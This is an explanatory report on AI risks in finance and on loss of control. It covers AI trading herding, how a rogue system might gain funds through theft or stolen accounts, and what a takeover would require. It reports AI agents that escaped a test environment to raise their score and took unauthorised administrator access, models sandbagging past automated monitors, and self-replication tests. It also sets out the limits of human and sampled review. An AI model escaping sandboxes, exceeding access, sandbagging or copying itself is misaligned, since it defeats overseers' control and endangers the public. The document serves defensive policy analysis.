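In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, questioned whether people would face AI alone, since they would also have AI to help them. He pointed out that people, too, can be hard to understand and have the wrong goals, and that finance already has ways to deal with this, such as demanding a deposit. A trader who puts up $10 million against a $100 million position can cover a 10% fall, and nobody needs to understand why the trader took the position. Rajan added that AI might go on buying when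 people panic.

Rajan suggested that the greatest danger might be AI traders all doing the same thing, as portfolio insurers did in 1987, but he doubted this was likely. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, and they produced three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because a poem has many good versions, whereas very bad news about a bank may have one obvious response. The deposits that traders keep with brokers also offer limited protection, because when prices fall, brokers demand more money, and traders who can't pay have to sell, which pushes prices down further.

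Brunnermeier and Rajan disagree less than their papers suggest. Brunnermeier says that he is preparing for an extreme case and that the advantages of AI in finance, such as cheaper advice and better fraud detection, probably outweigh the risks. Rajan agrees that there is much to prepare for but wants more experience before anyone changes policy. Waiting seems right for an expensive change such as splitting markets, since simulations still give conflicting results about how AI traders behave. But there is little reason to delay Brunnermeier's much cheaper proposal to test what would happen if a widely used AI model suddenly failed.

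### Whether an AI could use markets to gain money and influence

An AI agent cannot legally own money, so it would have to use an account in someone else's name, most easily the one its operator has already given it. A firm would probably trust a successful trading agent with more and more money. The firm would still own the money and could close the account at any time, if its managers were willing to give up the profits.

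An agent acting without permission would have to steal access to an account, open one under a false identity or persuade a person to help. Banks and brokers must check who a new customer is, but checking who is using an existing account is harder. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an AI agent to act in their account (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

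Honest trading would probably be a slow way to get rich. At 20% a year, which very few funds sustain for long, turning $10,000 into $1 billion takes 63 years. Medallion, a very successful American fund, reportedly averaged about 66% a year before fees over three decades, and even that rate would take nearly 23 years. Medallion's managers also limited its size, because large trades move prices against the trader. A more intelligent system might find better opportunities, but its large trades would move prices too.

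Theft would be faster, and it is harder to reverse in cryptocurrency than in the banking system. In February 2016 thieves used stolen credentials to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Banks blocked or recovered most of it, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and no bank was involved that could have stopped the transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

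Profits from shares are easier to stop. In the United States, cash and shares normally change hands one working day after a trade, and a broker can freeze an account before the money leaves it. The limits on orders and the power to cancel mistaken trades, described earlier, also apply. Except for the automatic limits, these safeguards work only if someone notices the problem in time. Knight's staff, for example, overlooked the e-mails that identified their error.

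Buying influence openly would attract attention, since anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's shares must disclose it. Brunnermeier describes a less visible route, in which AI traders manoeuvre a central bank into having to rescue the market. Firms already have an interest in such rescues, so they might not closely examine how their agents had caused one. But this is a thought experiment, and the money would go to the firms rather than to the agents.

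An AI system that already had stolen access or human helpers could therefore raise some of its funds in markets, but money alone would not put it beyond human control (see "What a takeover would require, and how control could be lost without one").

### What regulators have proposed

Official concern has grown quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank did not currently see a systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning was about what could happen, so it doesn't contradict his earlier statement about the risk at the time.

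In November, the committee considered what might happen when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee also wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. In the United States, 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its own November report named AI as a risk to financial stability. But their worries included cyberattacks and a fall in the shares of AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence about trading agents.

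Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter, citing its simulations and scenario tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also studying AI agents in trading and payments in detail. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation in June on how firms should adopt AI responsibly. That month, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks further. In November the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more testing of AI models before and after release and better reporting of incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

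Breeden has come closest to proposing specific controls. She raised the possibility of building public goals into trading agents' objectives, and of new safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also said that requiring a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

These are studies, consultations and suggestions, and the binding rules for AI trading agents are mainly those written for earlier programs. Some of those rules suit AI agents well, because a limit on a firm's orders works whatever produced them. Herding is harder to regulate with such rules. European firms must already record which algorithm was behind an order, but regulators can't tell from that record which AI model the algorithm uses or how many other firms use the same one.

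## What a takeover would require, and how control could be lost without one

To take and keep control of a power grid or a nuclear force against its operators' will, an AI system would need a reason, access, the skill to act unnoticed, a way to survive being switched off, and people or machines to maintain it. A brief but damaging seizure would not require anyone or anything to maintain the system.

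Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, and two colleagues made a similar list for the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They asked whether an AI system could cause it, not whether one would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the system would need all four of the following: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical means, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on after society began to collapse.

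### Reason, access and concealment

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July left their test environment to get a better score. Nobody has found an AI system that pursues lasting power over people as an aim of its own.

The July agents also showed that AI systems can obtain access nobody gave them, since they gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research systems. There is no public evidence that an AI system has taken control of a power grid, a bank or a weapon from its operators. But an AI system may not need to take control if people are willing to give it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The listings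 do not show how many people used these tools or whether the tools worked as advertised.

Stix and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do with its tools from what it has permission to do. For example, an agent connected to a payment system can move money, and a separate setting determines whether it may do so without asking. They recommend giving an agent only the tools and permissions that its task requires, and warn that a more capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more of both. One remedy would be to have someone who does not work with the agent decide what access it gets.

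Evidence about concealment is mixed. The July agents went unnoticed for days, but largely because OpenAI had missed or dismissed earlier warnings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had sandbagged unprompted and found none, but it relied on the models' chains of thought, so it would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention. No test has shown a model hiding a plan for months from people who were looking for it.

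### Surviving being switched off

Switching off a system does not stop copies of it that are running elsewhere. *RepliBench* (2025) describes 86 tasks, in 20 groups, that AISI uses to test the skills a system would need to make such copies. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on other machines, and keeping it running there.

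The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to do so unprompted.

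An average success rate of 60% can make a model look closer to replicating than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only about 6% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout. The UK AI Security Institute says that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but that success on every task would not prove it could.

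In May 2026 Palisade Research reported an experiment in which AI models combined some of these stages by breaking into other computers and copying themselves onto them. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), the researchers believed that nobody had demonstrated this before. They had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, and real networks are often better protected and monitored.

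Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* includes both this warning and the view of a sceptic who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The experiment does not support a claim as strong as Ladish's. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites an earlier paper's argument that a system's goals, persistence and access matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

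A model's size can also make it hard to copy and run elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, and the receiving computer would need expensive specialised chips to run it. Smaller models are easier to copy but usually less capable. This obstacle will shrink if developers keep making smaller models more capable.

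A system might also copy itself because doing so seems necessary for its work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test scenario in which an automatic process repeatedly scales down services to free up computing power. An agent responsible for keeping such a service available could treat copying itself as part of the job.

The last requirement, maintenance, is the furthest from being met. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their chips come from factories that depend on thousands of suppliers. No AI system has shown that it could run all this without people. A rogue system would therefore need human helpers, although some of them might not know they were helping an AI. This dependence protects people against a lasting takeover, but not against one that does its damage within hours.

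### Why nuclear forces are hard to seize

Nuclear states do not publish the details of their launch systems, but the main obstacles to seizing one are well known. Networks that carry launch orders are separate from the internet, and one American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Malware can still reach an isolated network. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network with no internet connection. But an AI that got into a launch network would still have to persuade people to turn the keys.

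Launching an American missile from a silo requires people to do physical things in separate places. Two officers compare the order with sealed codes and turn their keys together, and normally a second crew at another site must do the same. If a forged order had to deceive five people, and each independently had a 10% chance of being fooled, it would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

These checks confirm that an order is genuine, but not that the reason for it is true. If false information convinced a president that missiles were on their way, the president could give a genuine order that would pass every check. In the simplified example, the chance of success would rise from one in 100,000 to one in ten, because only one person would have to be fooled. In reality, advisers and separate sensors would make the deception harder, but the president would have only minutes to consult them.

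Analysts therefore take deception more seriously than a direct seizure. The nuclear scenario in the full study by Vermeer's team includes two routes to war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In one, governments give AI a place in the chain of decisions, and in the other, misleading messages or false technical data deceive the leaders. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had similarly argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. According to Government Executive (2018), experts at RAND's workshops worried that commanders might order a strike on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. That information could be wrong by mistake or through deliberate deception.

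AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's political opinions in conversation, and that training a model to persuade makes a bigger difference than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about a nuclear crisis, since volunteers discussing politics have no radar data to check or colleagues to consult.

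Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would probably not cause human extinction even if it launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. People are too numerous and too widely spread, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. This is only partly reassuring, because a war that killed most of humanity would still not meet the study's standard of extinction.

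The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and ended less certain of it. They considered engineered pandemics and the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases plausible extinction threats, though immensely difficult to carry out and impossible to cause by accident. Vermeer thinks someone might build an AI system with all four necessary abilities, perhaps unintentionally, but he does not think this justifies halting AI development.

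### How people could give up control step by step

People can also lose control of a system that nobody has attacked and that is working as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation as a control loop. The people in charge can lose control if they lack accurate information about the system, misunderstand how it behaves, or cannot change it in time.

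Imagine an electricity company whose software recommends how to route power. Twelve operators check every recommendation before approving it. The software performs well, and when the operators overrule it, they are usually wrong. Careful checking begins to look like a waste of time, so approval becomes routine. The operators gradually stop keeping track of the network for themselves.

The company then notices that its twelve operators almost always approve what the software recommends, so it keeps only three. New recruits never learn to run the network by hand, and the older operators get out of practice, as happened to the doctors who became worse at finding tumours after working with AI. Meanwhile, a rival that lets its software act without approval responds faster and charges less, so the first company drops the approval step too.

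Five years later the software develops a serious fault. With twelve practised operators, the company could have returned to manual control that day, but recruiting and training them would now take two years. The company has also redesigned the network around decisions that software makes every second. Its managers still have the authority to switch the software off, but that would cause a blackout. Brunnermeier fears a similar problem in markets, where regulators might not dare to stop AI traders.

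Each step was reasonable for the people who took it, so a general promise to keep humans in charge would not have prevented the outcome. Experiments on automation bias support the early steps, but the whole sequence is still a prediction. It can also be avoided at a known cost. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and an electricity company could likewise require its staff to run part of the network by hand every month.

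Stix and colleagues call the end of such a process a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, whether a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to automate, and that it would then very likely face a loss-of-control threat eventually. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

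### How many decisions a person can review

Suppose 100 AI agents each submit one decision a minute for approval, or 6,000 an hour in total. The table shows how many people would be needed to review them.

| Time spent on each decision | Decisions one person can review in an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 1,000 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 300 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 50 |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 9 |

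Three minutes is barely enough to read a proposal, check one fact independently and think about what could go wrong. A single reviewer responsible for all 6,000 decisions would have 0.6 seconds for each. The agents in the July attack exchanged about 600 messages and files an hour on average. Five people would have had to work day and night just to spend 30 seconds on each message or file.

Checking a random sample usually catches common errors but misses most rare ones. If 10% of the decisions are bad, a person who reviews 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if only six of the 6,000 are bad, the chance is about 2%.

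An AI monitor could choose which decisions a person sees. If it flagged 60 an hour, three people could spend three minutes on each. If those 60 included five of the six bad decisions, the reviewers would never see the sixth. They would also find 11 harmless decisions for every bad one, and might start approving the flagged ones by habit too.

Requiring approval only for actions that people cannot easily undo would make better use of human attention. If one decision in 300 is irreversible, the agents produce 20 of those an hour, which one person can review properly. But somebody must first identify these decisions correctly, and agents might reach an irreversible result through many small steps that each look harmless. Limits on the total an agent can spend, delete or send would help with the second problem, because they apply however many steps the agent takes.

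### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument about single organisations to all of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted.

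A government that collects most of its revenue from income tax has to keep its citizens working and reasonably content. A government that collected most of it from a few companies running AI systems could ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written news and entertainment could influence what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people had permanently lost their influence, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

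Critics object that people would own the AI systems and could use them to protect their own interests. If the systems did what their owners wanted, they could warn people who were losing influence and help them prevent it. Pensioners keep their property and a lot of political power even though they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition can push everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. A company that slowed down after its AI system's warning might lose its customers to one that did not.

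Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly. Slow change would give voters and courts time to respond, but this doesn't fully rebut Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the change to be gradual. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

The argument is convincing about incentives. Institutions do tend to neglect people they do not need, and people who own no AI systems would gain nothing from ownership. The argument is much weaker on permanence, because the problem would last only if laws, elections and property rights all failed to correct it at every stage. A country could also lose some democratic control without humanity losing control of AI, because a small group might still direct the systems.

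### Preparing for an emergency

The British government commissioned RAND to study how countries should respond to a loss-of-control emergency, according to the House of Lords Library. The resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps at every stage. Governments and companies did not agree on which warning signs mattered, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

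Somani and colleagues recommended agreed criteria for detection, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and fast, flexible ways to contain a system. They also wanted governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew of its own role in it, which supported the researchers' concern about detection.

The American government held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. The exercise was useful practice in sharing information, but it did not test how to respond to an AI system that no one controlled.

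RAND has since rehearsed that case in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players took the roles of senior American security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems. The players favoured completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a fast way to identify the source. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services and a detailed plan, and said that the United States had no such plan.

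Many players thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread. Their view partly reflects the game's scenario, which assumed the agents had already spread worldwide, so it is better evidence about missing plans than about what AI systems can do.

By February 2026, RAND's *Infinite Potential* series had included 26 games on loss of control, with scenarios ranging from European energy to business and civil society. In the scenario for another seven games, completed by April, China exploited American anger about AI and then attacked data centres and other AI infrastructure. From these seven games, RAND again found that players could not identify attackers quickly enough, and that state officials might have to respond first without clear communication with Washington.

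*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, according to the article. OpenAI said that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Much of the planning concerns how to educate Congress after a disaster, which would not help contain an AI system.

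Laws have begun to address loss of control. Stix and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to assess and reduce the risk. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. Britain had no law specific to AI in January 2026. The American and European measures mostly concern assessment and reporting, and they do not establish who would take charge in an emergency.

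Some proposals would require advanced AI systems to have a kill switch. This is practical for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, though even there a switch may fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions an unnamed start-up that paused testing after a kill switch did not stop a rogue agent. A developer's switch would not reach copies of a freely downloadable model on other people's computers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has suggested making cloud companies legally liable for escaped systems on their hardware, which would give them a reason to look for such systems and shut them down. The House of Lords Library lists this among proposals to reduce the risk.

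If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, only drastic options would remain. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs deployed against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none was reliable. The first two would also damage communications and services needed for recovery. Early detection and limits on access are therefore much more valuable than these last resorts.

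Emergency plans also need limits on the people who use them. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and defined disasters broadly. In a declared AI emergency, those laws could let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. The article argues that states should require independently verified evidence before a governor can use such powers, and should limit how long they last. It cites Pennsylvania, where voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, but only in 2021, after the governor had used the powers during the pandemic.
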